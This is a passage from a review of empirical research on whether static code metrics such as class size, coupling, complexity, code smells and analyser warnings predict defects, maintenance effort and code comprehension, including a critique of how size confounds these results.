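| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 | 2.15 |
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
| Lack of cohesion (LCOM) | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.86 |

After the researchers controlled for size, none of the five metrics was significantly associated with faults in the statistical sense, while lines of code was in every model. Depth of inheritance and the average number of parameters per method had shown no association even when tested alone. The researchers dropped three other metrics, including number of children, because fewer than six classes scored above zero on them. The conclusions did not change when the researchers took logarithms of the variables, or when they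 controlled for which programmer had written each class, which they could do for 159 of the 174 classes.

These results show that earlier studies overstated the evidence for the metrics, but not that the metrics have no effect. Longer classes mostly have higher WMC in the sample of 174 classes, so the data can't separate the effects of length and WMC precisely. The published coefficients and p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9 for WMC's odds ratio after size control, and 0.7 to 1.5 for CBO's, so a moderate effect in either direction would fit the data.

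El Emam and colleagues also found exceptions when they reanalysed another team's data on 32 C++ classes from a real-time telecommunications system. Several design metrics were still associated with the number of faults after they controlled for size, including the number of attributes in a class, how often it read or wrote data, and how many states it could be in. How a class handles data and state may therefore matter more than how many methods it has, but 32 classes are too few to settle the question.

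### Whether size is a cause or a consequence

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to treating size as a confounder. A confounder has to come before the variable whose effect it distorts, as smoking might come before both coffee drinking and lung disease. Size doesn't clearly come before the other metrics. A designer may decide which classes will depend on each other before anyone writes the code, and those decisions influence how long each class becomes. Evanco also argued that adding size to a model of defects can make the model internally inconsistent. Part of the difficulty with a metric like WMC is that a programmer can hardly add methods to a class while keeping its length the same.

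A team that only wants to find faulty classes can ignore this objection, but a team that wants to prevent faults by reducing coupling needs to know whether coupling causes them. Coupling may cause faults by making classes longer, and controlling for size would hide that effect. It is hard to tell from data on existing classes whether coupling makes classes longer or longer classes end up with more coupling. El Emam and colleagues avoided claiming causation in either direction.

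Later researchers treated size as a mediator, a variable through which a metric affects defects. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) reports that Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014 with six open-source systems and found that size did mediate the metrics' relationship with defects. Tahir and colleagues considered the earlier study's statistical test weak and repeated the analysis on 23 Java systems with about 11,400 classes. They split each metric's association with defects into a part that runs through size and a part that remains when the model includes size. They estimated the uncertainty of each part by recalculating it on 5,000 random resamples of the data. The table shows four of their results for the number of defects in Mylyn, an Eclipse project, and Xerces, an Apache project.

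| System and metric | Total effect | Through size | Remaining effect | Counted as mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mylyn, RFC | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0000 (not significant) | No |
| Mylyn, CBO | 0.0064 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 | Yes |
| Xerces, WMC | 0.0744 | 0.0646 | 0.0099 (not significant) | No |
| Xerces, CBO | 0.1008 | 0.0630 | 0.0379 | Yes |

By this method, size mediated the effect of CBO in 13 of the 23 systems but showed no consistent pattern for the other metrics. Tahir and colleagues concluded that their results partly contradicted El Emam's, and advised researchers to control for size only in systems where they can show it has an effect.

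Tahir and colleagues counted a case as mediation only if the metric kept a significant effect of its own after accounting for size. A "no" in their table can therefore mean either that size explained none of the association between the metric and defects or that it explained all of it. In Mylyn, for example, RFC got a "no" because size explained its entire association with defects. The 13 systems counted as mediation for CBO are those where size explained only part of the association. CBO therefore has the best evidence of a separate link to defects, and the results as a whole are closer to El Emam's than the conclusion suggests.

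Tahir and colleagues also tested for moderation, where a metric's association with defects is stronger or weaker in larger classes. They found moderation in 10 of the 23 systems for RFC and for fan-out, the number of other classes a class refers to. In Mylyn and Xerces, the association between fan-out and the number of defects weakened as classes got longer. A limit on fan-out that makes sense for short classes may therefore be wrong for long ones.

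RFC, the best-supported exception, does not hold up reliably either. In their 2026 study of programs built around language models, Xu and colleagues found that RFC was still associated with maintenance activity, which they measured instead of defects, after they controlled for size. But when they tested their strongest metrics on 20 components from six new repositories, two of their own metrics kept their strength, while the traditional ones, including RFC, did not.

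### Finding defects by length alone

A metric that only tracks size can still help a team find defects, because longer files tend to have more of them. Menzies, Greenwald and Frank (2007) trained simple statistical models on static metrics from eight NASA datasets. On average, the models flagged 71% of the defective modules and 25% of the clean ones. In a system of 1,000 modules, 100 of them defective, they would flag 71 defective modules and 225 clean ones. About three in four warnings would be false, but a reviewer who read only the flagged modules would find most of the defective ones in less than a third of the system.

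More elaborate models and longer lists of metrics haven't improved defect prediction much. Hall and colleagues (2012) reviewed prediction models published from 2000 to 2010 and found that logistic regression and naive Bayes, two of the simplest methods, performed comparatively well. When Jiarpakdee and colleagues removed metrics that overlapped heavily with others from 15 defect datasets, prediction performance fell by less than five percentage points. They also cite a survey in which 63% of defect studies from 2000 to 2011 had not dealt with overlapping metrics. Those studies' claims about which metric matters most are therefore unreliable, even where their predictions were good.

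In *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (2018), Zhou and colleagues tested ManualDown, a model that needs no training data. It ranks modules from longest to shortest and predicts that the longest are the most likely to be defective. Zhou and colleagues compared it with published cross-project models, which are trained on some projects and applied to another. ManualDown, or its reverse, ManualUp, performed as well as most of these models or better. According to Xu and colleagues, the comparison covered 72 studies.

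Scoring a newly generated program resembles cross-project prediction, because in both cases the code has no defect records of its own to learn from. A developer who wants to flag risky code with a combination of static metrics should therefore first check that it beats sorting the code by length. Researchers still leave out this check. *Unveiling Hybrid Cyclomatic Complexity* (Cernău, Dioșan and Șerban, 2025) tested whether counting the complexity that a class inherits from its parents helps predict defects. Its models used measures of complexity, cohesion and inheritance but not lines of code, so the results can't show whether inherited complexity predicts anything that length would not.

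ManualUp predicts that the shortest modules are the most defective, the opposite of ManualDown. Both can do well, but on different measures. Longer modules are more likely to have at least one defect, but they also take longer to review. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 1,000 lines. One file of that length might have four defects, while twenty files of 50 lines might have six between them. Reading the short files finds more defects for the same effort, but the reviewer also has to open at least 14 files with no defects. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) describes the same trade-off in real data, where ManualUp finds more bugs than rival methods but sends reviewers to more clean modules first.

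Whether any of this saves money is a separate question, which Tunkel and Herbold (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential*, studied with a simple cost model. It assumes that the cost of reviewing a file is proportional to its length and that the review finds every defect. The model then depends on one ratio, the cost of a defect that reaches users divided by the cost of reviewing one line. Prediction saves money only if this ratio lies between two bounds:

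lower bound = lines in flagged files / defects caught

upper bound = lines in unflagged files / defects missed

A defect prediction model saves money only if the cost of a missed defect, divided by the cost of reviewing a line, falls between two bounds. It is cheaper to review nothing below the lower bound and everything above the upper one. Suppose a system has 100,000 lines and 50 defects, and a model catches 30 of them by flagging 30,000 lines. The model saves money if a missed defect costs between 1,000 and 3,500 times as much as reviewing a line. If it had to flag 60,000 lines to catch the same 30 defects, both bounds would be 2,000 and it could never save money.

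Such a range existed in only 63% of cases for the best model that Tunkel and Herbold tested. They found no stable relationship between potential savings and the usual measures of prediction accuracy. A few very large files account for most of the review cost, but the accuracy measures mostly count each file equally. Predictions that depend on size therefore have another weakness, because the largest files they flag are also the most expensive to review.

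### Why a file's history predicts better

Process metrics, which come from a file's history, usually predict defects better than static metrics. Nagappan and Ball (2005) measured how much code had recently changed in each component of Windows Server 2003, relative to the component's size. They used this to separate fault-prone components from others with 89% accuracy. Majumder, Mody and Menzies (2020), in *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics*, found six earlier papers that compared the two kinds directly. In four, process metrics did better, and in one there was little difference. In the sixth, combining the two beat static metrics alone in all nine software versions tested, but beat process metrics alone in only five.

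Majumder and colleagues then made a much larger comparison, using 722,471 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 700 Java projects on GitHub. They used 45 static metrics and about 20 process metrics, including the number of developers who had worked on a file, their experience, the lines added and deleted, and the activity in files that changed at the same time.

| Median result for the best model | Process metrics | Static metrics |
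|---|---|---|
| Share of defective files found (recall) | 98% | 44% |
| AUC | 95% | 54% |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defective file above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On this evidence, static metrics are almost useless for predicting defects.

The true gap is probably smaller. To build the dataset, the researchers searched commit messages for words such as "bug" and "fix" and traced each fix back to the change that introduced the bug. Every defective version of a file therefore has a clean counterpart from after the fix. A fix often changes only a few lines, so both versions can have nearly the same length, complexity and coupling, and no model could tell them apart from these numbers. The fixed version also has a longer history, which may give models that use process metrics a clue they would not have in practice. The process metrics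 also include the length of the file before the change. But smaller studies with other designs also tend to favour process metrics, so this dataset alone can't account for their advantage.

Rahman and Devanbu (2013) studied 12 projects and proposed that models trained on static metrics keep flagging the same files because most files, and therefore their metrics, change little from one release to the next. These models find defects that recur in those files but miss defects that appear elsewhere. Process metrics measure recent activity, such as a hurried rewrite or a new developer's changes, which is often when new defects arise. In their 700 projects, Majumder and colleagues also found that static metrics were more strongly correlated between releases than process metrics, and that models based on static metrics tended to find recurring defects.

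The larger sample also casts doubt on attempts to name the best individual metrics. When Majumder and colleagues ranked metrics by importance, the rankings from a handful of projects differed greatly from those for all 700. Nagappan and colleagues had earlier found that no single set of complexity metrics worked best across five Microsoft systems. A developer who builds a score from the metrics that mattered in one set of projects has little reason to expect it to work in another.

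Process metrics can't fill this gap for generated code. A new program has no history, so they can't rank candidate solutions to the same problem. A patch to an existing project has somewhat more to measure, because the files it changes have histories. A reviewer can use these to identify risky files that deserve more testing. But candidate patches to the same file share that history and differ only in what they change. Most of the measures that can still compare them, such as the number of lines added and deleted or files touched, are measures of size.

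### What analyser warnings catch

Unlike the other metrics, a warning can in principle identify a specific mistake at a specific line. Habib and Pradel (2018) tested this in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* by running three popular bug finders, Google's Error Prone, Facebook's Infer and SpotBugs, on code containing 594 known real bugs from 15 Java projects. They matched warnings to the lines that developers had later fixed, then checked by hand whether each matched warning described the actual bug. Together the tools caught 27 of the 594 bugs (4.5%), with little overlap between the bugs each tool found.

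Many of the bugs the tools missed were errors in the logic of a particular application. An analyser can detect the possible use of a missing value because this is a mistake in almost any program, but it can't detect that a shop wrongly applies a discount after tax unless someone has specified the correct order. A lack of warnings is therefore very weak evidence that a program is correct, and tests are needed to check that it does what it is supposed to do.

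The 4.5% figure probably understates what analysers can do with unreviewed code. All 594 bugs had survived long enough to enter a project's records, so compilers, reviewers and sometimes the analysers themselves had already had a chance to remove the most recognisable mistakes. Code that a model has just generated has not been through these checks and may contain more of the mistakes that analysers recognise.

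In *Are SonarQube Rules Inducing Bugs?*, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2020) tested whether code that breaks a SonarQube rule is more likely to have faults later. SonarQube is a widely used analyser whose Java rules cover likely bugs, security problems and "code smells", which are signs of poor design. The researchers studied 21 established open-source projects, traced faults back to the commits that introduced them, and used machine learning to find which rule violations were associated with those commits. Only 26 of the 202 kinds of violation had any link with faults, and that link was weak. The violations that SonarQube labels as bugs generally had no link with faults.

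This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Microsoft. In a 2005 study of Windows Server 2003, Nagappan and Ball found that components with more analyser warnings per line also had more defects per line in pre-release testing. They could separate high-quality from low-quality components with 83% accuracy. Two differences help reconcile the studies. The Microsoft tools checked mainly for specific programming errors, such as reading memory before writing to it, and did not check style. Nagappan and Ball also compared whole components, while Lenarduzzi and colleagues looked at individual commits. A component written in a hurry may have many warnings and many defects, even if no warning points to a defect. Warning density can then identify the component as risky without showing what to fix.

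At this coarser level, warnings and static metrics may be about equally useful. Majumder and colleagues describe a study in which Rahman and colleagues compared three Java analysers (FindBugs, Jlint and PMD) with statistical models that predict defects. The two approaches did not differ significantly in how many defects they found for the same amount of review.

Fault warnings and style warnings need different kinds of evidence. In Java, comparing two strings with == checks whether they are the same object in memory, but the programmer almost always wants to know whether they have the same characters. A developer can confirm a warning about this fault by writing a test that fails. A missing comment or a long line doesn't make a program go wrong, so it would be surprising if warnings about them predicted defects. Some rules fall in between. An unused variable is harmless in itself, but it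 may mean that the programmer calculated a value and forgot to use it.

Style violations are often far more common than likely faults, so they can dominate a total warning count. Longer files also have more places to break a rule. Unless an analyst separates the rules and controls for file size, the total may predict defects little better than the number of lines does. A developer who uses warnings to make generated code more correct would do better to select rules that detect specific faults, and to check on a sample of that code how often each rule's warnings are correct.

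## Which metrics predict maintenance effort

Maintenance is the work developers do on a program after its first release, such as fixing faults, adapting the code to new platforms and adding features. It often costs more than writing the program did. Tests don't measure this cost, so developers who use static metrics to train or judge a code model usually hope that the metrics do. How well the metrics predict maintenance effort depends partly on what researchers count as effort.

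### How researchers measure effort

The most direct measure of maintenance effort is the time developers spend on a task. Few companies record hours for each file, and experiments require paying programmers for weeks, so studies that measure time cover only a handful of developers and systems. Time also depends on the developer's skill and how well they already know the code.

Most researchers use change-proneness as a proxy for maintenance effort, because they can calculate it for thousands of files from a project's history. The simplest version counts revisions. But one developer may record a day's work as ten small commits and another as a single large one, and a corrected comment counts as much as a rewritten algorithm. Other versions measure the size of the changes, either in lines or as edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the old code into the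 new. By these measures, an easy 50-line addition counts as far more effort than a one-character fix that took two days to find. All versions also count change against the code, even when it adds a feature that users wanted, so code that everyone is afraid to change scores well.

Small choices in the calculation can reverse a result. Chowdhury and colleagues describe two methods from Checkstyle, a Java tool. Developers revised the first 18 times, with a total edit distance of 1,983 characters, and the second three times, with a total of 428. The first took more maintenance, but its average edit distance per revision is lower, at 110 characters against 143. In *Impact of Methodological Choices on the Analysis of Code Metrics and Maintenance*, Ahmad, Chowdhury and Holmes give the example of another Checkstyle method, which began with 31 lines, grew to 108 and ended with 22 after 73 revisions.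 A researcher who measured only the latest version would record a short method with many revisions and miss that it had once been much longer.

A third approach is to ask experienced developers how maintainable the code looks. Their ratings can reflect things that no metric counts, such as misleading names. But raters can see how long and how deeply nested the code is, so a metric may match their ratings because both depend on length, whether or not length makes the code harder to maintain.

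Total maintenance effort depends on how often code changes and how much work each change takes. Revision counts mostly measure how often code changes, while hours spent on a fixed task mostly measure the work per change. A metric can predict one without predicting the other.

### The case that only size matters

Yossi Gil and Gal Lalouche made the strongest sceptical argument in *On the Correlation Between Size and Metric Validity* (2017). For each of 26 metrics, including the CK metrics, they calculated how strongly it correlated with code size and how strongly it correlated with outcomes such as changes and bugs. The first correlation predicted the second almost exactly, with an R² as high as 0.97 in some tests. The more closely a metric tracked size, the better it predicted outcomes, and none did better than its correlation with size would suggest. Adjusting the metrics for size removed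 most of their predictive power, and Gil and Lalouche concluded that size was the only valid metric in the set.

Gil and Lalouche found no metric that predicted changes better than its correlation with size implies. If complexity, coupling and cohesion each had their own effect on maintenance, some metrics should do so. This finding differs from that of El Emam and colleagues, who showed that a single metric failed to predict faults once size was controlled for.

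Lalouche (2017) reached a similar conclusion in doctoral research on whether groups of metrics are reliable. He used principal component analysis, which combines many overlapping metrics into a few uncorrelated ones. Earlier researchers had labelled such components size, coupling and complexity, but in Lalouche's data only the size component stayed consistent between projects, or even between versions of the same project. The other components may still describe something real in a given project, but a score built from them has no clear meaning in other projects.

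But Gil and Lalouche compared whole files, and most metrics correlate more strongly with line count when summed over a file than when measured for single functions. Their result therefore doesn't show whether metrics add information beyond line count when each function is scored separately.

### What seven metrics add for Java methods

Chowdhury and colleagues tested this with the change histories of 733,577 methods from their 47 Java projects. They used a tool called CodeShovel to track each method through renames and moves. Older methods have had more time to change, so they kept only methods at least two years old, about 80% of the total, and counted only the changes in each method's first two years. They also matched each change to the metric's value at the time. If a method's complexity went from 5 to 3 and back to 5, with edits of 10, 20 and 30 characters at those stages, they assigned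 40 characters to a complexity of 5 and 20 to a complexity of 3.

The study compared seven metrics with four measures of change: revisions, lines added and deleted, lines added only, and edit distance. The last column of the table shows how each metric performed on only the methods longer than 32 lines.

| Metric | What it is based on | Value beyond size in long methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | Decisions | Holds up |
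| McClure's metric | Comparisons, and the variables that control decisions | Holds up |
| Fan-out | Calls to other methods | Holds up |
| Maintainability Index | Halstead volume, cyclomatic complexity and lines | Holds up |
| Nested block depth | The deepest level of nesting | Falls sharply |
| Indentation spread | Standard deviation of the spaces that start each line | Falls sharply |
| Buse's readability score | A model's estimate of readability, from 0 to 1 | Almost disappears |

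The researchers first reproduced the evidence for both sides of the old dispute from the same data. All seven metrics correlated with the number of revisions in every project, and earlier supporters had taken such correlations as proof that metrics work. But each metric correlated with length in roughly the same direction and as strongly as it did with revisions, as sceptics had argued. Dividing the metrics by lines of code again produced correlations that seemed to support them, but this method doesn't remove the effect of size.

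Chowdhury and colleagues then used regression to control for length. Adding any of the seven metrics to a model based on length improved its fit for every measure of change. When the outcome was the number of revisions, the readability score improved the fit by at least 10% in more than 80% of projects and at least doubled it in 20% of them. The Maintainability Index improved the fit even more. When the outcome was edit distance, nesting depth and indentation spread improved the fit more than the readability score did. They concluded that metrics are useful even after controlling for size, and that it is wrong to claim only size matters.

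The percentages are relative to the fit of a model based on length, but the paper doesn't report that fit. If length explained 8% of the variation in revisions, a 10% improvement would raise this to 8.8%, and a doubling to 16%. The largest percentage gains can occur where length explained almost nothing. Statistical significance is also easy to reach with so much data, since the largest project, Hadoop, has 70,081 methods. The researchers added the metrics one at a time, so the gains may overlap.

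The success of the Maintainability Index is suspicious because a formula using only line count can nearly reproduce the index. The index may succeed because it contains the logarithm of length, whereas the regressions appear to use the plain line count. If a 100-line method changes less than ten times as often as a 10-line one, a linear model fits poorly and adding a logarithm improves the fit. The index would then improve predictions while measuring only size. A fairer test would include both the line count and its logarithm before adding the index.

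The same explanation may apply to the readability score. It was developed on snippets of at most 11 lines, and it rates nearly every method over 32 lines as equally unreadable. Among short methods, it therefore acts partly as another nonlinear measure of length. Among long methods, it improved the prediction of edit distance in only four projects.

Another problem with nesting depth is that it partly predicts indentation. Edit distance counts spaces, and programmers indent nested code, so adding a statement four levels deep takes more characters than adding the same statement at the top level. Chowdhury and colleagues regard this as a strength of edit distance, because other research suggests that changes inside nested blocks are more likely to introduce bugs. Fan-out, the number of calls a method makes, is less affected by both problems. It performed fairly steadily across short and long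 methods, which makes it one of the more convincing candidates for an effect beyond size.

The study weakens the claim that size explains everything, at least for single methods. It doesn't show that the other metrics add enough to matter in practice, and its two strongest results for revisions may be due to size.

### Are shorter methods cheaper?

If length is the best single predictor, a natural rule is to keep methods short. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes, 2022) recommends a limit of 24 lines. The study began with about 785,000 methods from 49 projects and kept 520,874 after excluding those that only read or set a value and those less than two years old.

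The 24-line limit is based on how long methods usually are, rather than on maintenance effort. The researchers gave each project equal weight and found that about 70% of the code was in methods of 24 lines or fewer. The same procedure gave a limit of 21 lines in the study of seven metrics. The researchers then found that methods of 25 to 36 lines were revised more often than shorter ones in every project, and that the difference was medium or large by the usual statistical labels in about 90% of projects. Further increases in length mostly made a small or negligible difference.

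This doesn't mean that maintenance effort jumps at line 25. The group below the limit includes methods of 1 to 24 lines, while the next group covers only 12 lengths, so the first comparison spans a much wider range of code. A limit of 15 or 30 lines might have looked equally good. The correlation between length and revisions also varied widely between projects. It was 0.56 in Voldemort, a database, but only 0.05 in docx4j, a library for office documents.

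Splitting a long method may only spread the same maintenance over several short ones. The researchers couldn't test this directly, because no project exists both with and without its long methods split. They instead looked for short methods that only one other short method called, and treated each such group as a long method that someone had already split. They compared each group's total revisions with those of single methods as long as the whole group. The groups changed less in 84 of 115 comparisons (73%), although most of the differences were negligible. Where the difference was larger, the groups changed less in 87% of comparisons.

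Adding up revisions probably makes splitting look worse than it is, because a single commit that touches both halves of a split method counts twice. But programmers didn't choose at random which code to split. They may find it easier to split code whose parts are already independent, and such code may need fewer changes anyway. The evidence suggests that splitting long methods does little harm, but it doesn't establish that splitting reduces maintenance effort.

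Ahmad and colleagues studied 1.6 million methods from 53 projects. Longer methods had more revisions in every project, but in about 70% of projects they had fewer revisions per line. A developer who can rewrite only a few methods should therefore start with long ones, because each is more likely to change. But these results don't show that splitting the same code into many more methods would make it change less.

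The relationship also depends on what counts as a change and when it happens. Length correlated with revisions most strongly in a method's first six months. When Ahmad and colleagues counted only changes to a method's body or signature, the correlation was at least 0.3 in 60% of projects, but no project reached that level when they counted only formatting, documentation and file moves. Studies that mix the two kinds of change may therefore understate how well metrics predict substantive changes.

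### Predicting change when a method is new

A judge of generated code has no change history to work with. *The Good, the Bad, and the Monstrous* (Chowdhury, 2024) tried to predict from a method's first version whether it would later change a great deal. The study covered the first five years of 407,202 methods from 45 projects, excluding methods less than five years old. About 43% of the methods never changed in that time. In most projects, the 20% of methods that changed most accounted for more than 80% of all edits, measured in characters.

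These methods also contained most of the bugs. In about 80% of projects, the top 20% of methods accounted for more than 60% of bugs under a broad definition, and more than 80% under a stricter one. Part of this overlap is unavoidable because Chowdhury identified bugs from the commits that fixed them, and every fix is also a change.

No single metric identified the heavily changed methods well. Chowdhury used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of methods and checks whether the one with the higher metric value also changed more.

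| Metric in a method's first version | Correlation with later edit distance |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.34 |
| Halstead length | 0.34 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.33 |
| Fan-out | 0.33 |
| Nested block depth | 0.31 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.30 |
| Buse's readability score | −0.25 |
| Comment lines relative to code | 0.19 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.34 means the longer of two methods changed more in about 67% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. The positive correlation for comments means methods with proportionally more comments tended to change more. Programmers tend to comment on difficult code, so this doesn't show that comments cause extra work, but it also doesn't support rewarding every comment, as some versions of the Maintainability Index do.

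Chowdhury then combined 17 metrics using five machine-learning algorithms, training on some projects and testing on others. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, found 81% of the heavily changed methods, and 75% of the methods it flagged were heavily changed. The other four algorithms performed about equally well.

These figures come from an easier task than a real judge would face. The first attempts included all methods and performed poorly, so Chowdhury removed the roughly 36% that had changed moderately and used the models only to separate heavily changed methods from those that never changed. Out of 1,000 typical methods, about 200 are heavily changed, 430 never change and 360 fall in between. At the reported accuracy, the random forest would correctly flag 162 of the heavily changed methods and wrongly flag 54 that never change. If it also flagged a third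 of those in between, the share of correct flags would drop from 75% to 48%.

Chowdhury also judged single metrics by their correlations and didn't train a baseline model on length alone, so it is unclear how much the other 16 metrics contributed. Removing the metrics most closely tied to length, but keeping length itself, lowered the random forest's F-measure (which combines precision and recall) only from 0.78 to 0.76.

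Chowdhury read the histories of 50 methods that looked simple but changed heavily. Twenty had started out incomplete, some completely empty. In 11, the changes were mostly to comments or formatting, and in 10 the tracking tool had probably confused two similar methods. He also examined 50 methods that looked complex but never changed. Eighteen set up configurations, 15 implemented algorithms such as sorting, and five parsed input. Developers may have little reason to touch such code once it works. A score that penalises its length and branches would penalise code that turned out to need very little maintenance.

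### What each change costs

A metric that predicts how often code changes may still fail to predict how much work each change takes. Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner studied the work per change in *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators* (2023), using three large Java systems (Artemis, RxJava and the Spring Framework). They used issue-tracker labels to separate bug fixes from improvements, counted the lines revised in each commit, and measured the code just before the change. Their metrics covered coupling, inheritance and duplicated code, with lines of code for comparison.

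Over the full histories, most correlations with the number of revised lines were within 0.3 of zero. The strongest was −0.45, for bug fixes in Spring, where fixes tended to be smaller in classes whose methods were used by many other classes. Developers may deliberately keep changes to such classes small. When Gregor and colleagues analysed each quarter separately, nearly every metric correlated positively in some quarters and negatively in others. One coupling metric in Spring ranged from −1 to +1. Correlations that extreme usually come from a few data points, so the quarterly results probably exaggerate how unstable the relationships are. The weak results over full histories don't have this problem, and lines of code did no better than the other metrics.

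Revised lines are a rough measure of effort, so Dag Sjøberg and colleagues recorded developers' time instead. They studied four Java systems that different companies had built to the same requirements, so the systems did the same job with different designs. This removes a problem common to most of the other studies, where complex files also have different purposes from simple ones. After two years of use, all four systems needed changes to keep working on a new platform. The researchers hired six professional developers, each of whom carried out the same three tasks on one system and then on a second. A plug-in in their programming environment logged how long they spent on each file.

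*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) compared whole systems using the Maintainability Index, several structural measures, size, and the code smells God Class (a class that does too much) and Feature Envy (a method that relies more on another class's data than on its own). The system rated most maintainable depended on the metric. Only larger size and lower cohesion were strongly associated with more hours of work.

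According to Gregor and colleagues, lines of code correlated perfectly with hours in this study, but only at 0.4 with the number of lines developers changed. Measuring hours and measuring changed lines can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same tasks, which is a serious problem for the much larger body of research that relies on changes alone. But the study covered only four systems, which can be ranked in 24 ways. A metric unrelated to effort would still rank them correctly about one time in 24, and the researchers tested several metrics, which made a chance match more likely.

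The second analysis, *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2013), examined individual files, which gave the researchers much more data. The developers each worked for three to four weeks and modified 298 Java files in total. After controlling for file size and the number of changes, Sjøberg and colleagues found that none of 12 code smells was associated with extra time on a file. One smell, Refused Bequest, in which a subclass ignores much of what it inherits, was associated with less time. Size and the number of changes explained almost all the variation that the model accounted for. The researchers suggested that teams might save more effort by reducing the amount of code and avoiding unnecessary changes than by removing smells.

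Controlling for the number of changes may hide part of the harm from smells. If a badly designed class forces a developer to make six edits where two should have been enough, the model attributes the extra work to the number of changes instead of the smell. A smell can also add work in other files. With Shotgun Surgery, for example, one change requires small edits in many classes, and the time is logged against all of them. The results are therefore evidence that smells don't make each edit slower, but weaker evidence that smells add no work overall.

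Khomh and colleagues tested 29 code smells against change histories and found that classes with smells generally changed more often than classes without them. But several smells are partly defined by size, and Olbrich and colleagues found that God classes and the similar Brain classes changed less per line of code than other classes. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, describes the evidence on directly measured effort as inconsistent once researchers account for size and past changes. Smells may still help a developer decide what to fix, since "this class does too much" is more specific than a high line count, but the measured reduction in effort from fixing them is much less certain.

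### Code Health and expert ratings

The most favourable results for a composite score come from its vendor, the code-analysis company CodeScene. CodeScene gives each file a Code Health score from 1 to 10, based on smells such as oversized functions, deep nesting and duplicated logic. In *Code Red* (2022), CodeScene founder Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg compared the score with defects and development time in 39 commercial codebases containing 30,737 files. They estimated development time by linking issue trackers to version histories.

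Files in the lowest band had 15 times as many defects as healthy files, and resolving an issue in them took 124% more time on average. The longest tasks in these files took up to nine times as long as the longest in healthy files, which would make schedules harder to predict.

Few other studies link a static score to development time in commercial software on this scale. But the headline figures compare groups of files without matching them for length, and a score that penalises oversized functions will tend to put long files in the lowest group. Unhealthy files may also belong to older or more difficult parts of a product, where any task would take longer. The comparison therefore can't show that raising a file's score would cut development time by a similar amount.

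*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) later compared Code Health with human judgment, using Java classes that software professionals had rated for maintainability. Code Health predicted the combined ratings about as accurately as the best machine-learning models, and better than the average individual expert. SonarQube's maintainability rating produced many false alarms. The ratings came from outside CodeScene, so this is a fairer test than one based on the company's own data, but the researchers still had a commercial interest in the result.

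Agreement with experts is also weaker evidence than hours saved. Gregor and colleagues note that size metrics and Cognitive Complexity were the best predictors of such human ratings in earlier research. A score can therefore match expert opinion largely by flagging long, deeply nested code. Independent researchers could test Code Health more convincingly by comparing files of equal length and similar purpose, and by measuring the hours developers spend on the same tasks before and after the score improves. Borg and others have begun to test whether the score predicts how well AI agents can edit a file.

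## Which metrics predict how well people understand code

Developers have to understand code before they can change it safely, and by common estimates they spend more than half of their working time reading it. Change histories show little of this work, so researchers run experiments in which people read code. The experiments measure how hard readers find the code, how long they take, how many questions they answer correctly, or how their brain activity changes.

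### Four outcomes that can disagree

Ratings of perceived difficulty are the easiest to collect. Many researchers call what these ratings measure "readability", which *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) treats separately from understandability. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with four lines of Java that fetch a stored cookie for a web address and add it to a request. The code is short and its names are clear, so most people would call it readable. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether fetching the cookie might return a missing value.

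Readers also misjudge their own understanding. In the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, developers said they understood a method in about 69% of cases. In about 20% of all cases, they claimed to understand the method but answered at most one of three questions correctly, so roughly three in ten of their claims were wrong.

Correct answers are better evidence, but they depend on the questions. Kasto and Whalley compared metrics with the exam results of 93 students on a first Java course. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were associated with how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English. Time is also ambiguous on its own, because a fast reader may have understood the code or merely skimmed it. Scalabrino and colleagues therefore combined the two:

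timed understanding = share of correct answers × (1 − time taken / longest time for that method)

A reader who answers two of three questions correctly in half the longest time scores 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33, and one who gives up scores 0.

### Testing 121 metrics

Scalabrino and colleagues used these outcomes to test 121 metrics. Most measured the code itself, 11 measured its documentation, and five measured the developer's experience or the popularity of the libraries in the code. The researchers used 50 methods, selected to differ as much as possible on the metrics, from ten Java systems. Sixty-three people, including 38 bachelor's students and 13 professional developers, read up to eight methods each, for 444 evaluations. They could look up other parts of the system and search the web.

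After removing metrics that nearly duplicated others, the researchers had 73 left. They counted only correlations of at least 0.1, and 51 of the metrics had none with any outcome. The strongest correlation was only about 0.16, and only one metric had a correlation above 0.1 with reading time. Years of Java experience had a correlation of 0.13 with correct answers, about the same as the best code metrics.

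Two features of the experiment made it hard for the metrics to predict understanding. All the methods had between 30 and 70 lines, so length varied less than it does in a typical project. The questions were about what a name meant, why the method called another part of the system, and why it used an external library. None were about which path the program would take under given conditions, where a count of branches should be most useful.

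Trockman and colleagues (2018) reanalysed an earlier version of the data, with 324 evaluations, to see whether metrics worked better together. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors which add little, and found a small but statistically significant relationship between code features and understanding. They concluded that a useful combined metric might be possible with more data.

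Scalabrino and colleagues then tried combinations of metrics on all 444 evaluations. Their best models reached correlations of 0.37 with correct answers and 0.36 with timed understanding. The best correlation with time alone was 0.18, and predictions were typically off by about two minutes, when the average reading time was less than two and a half minutes.

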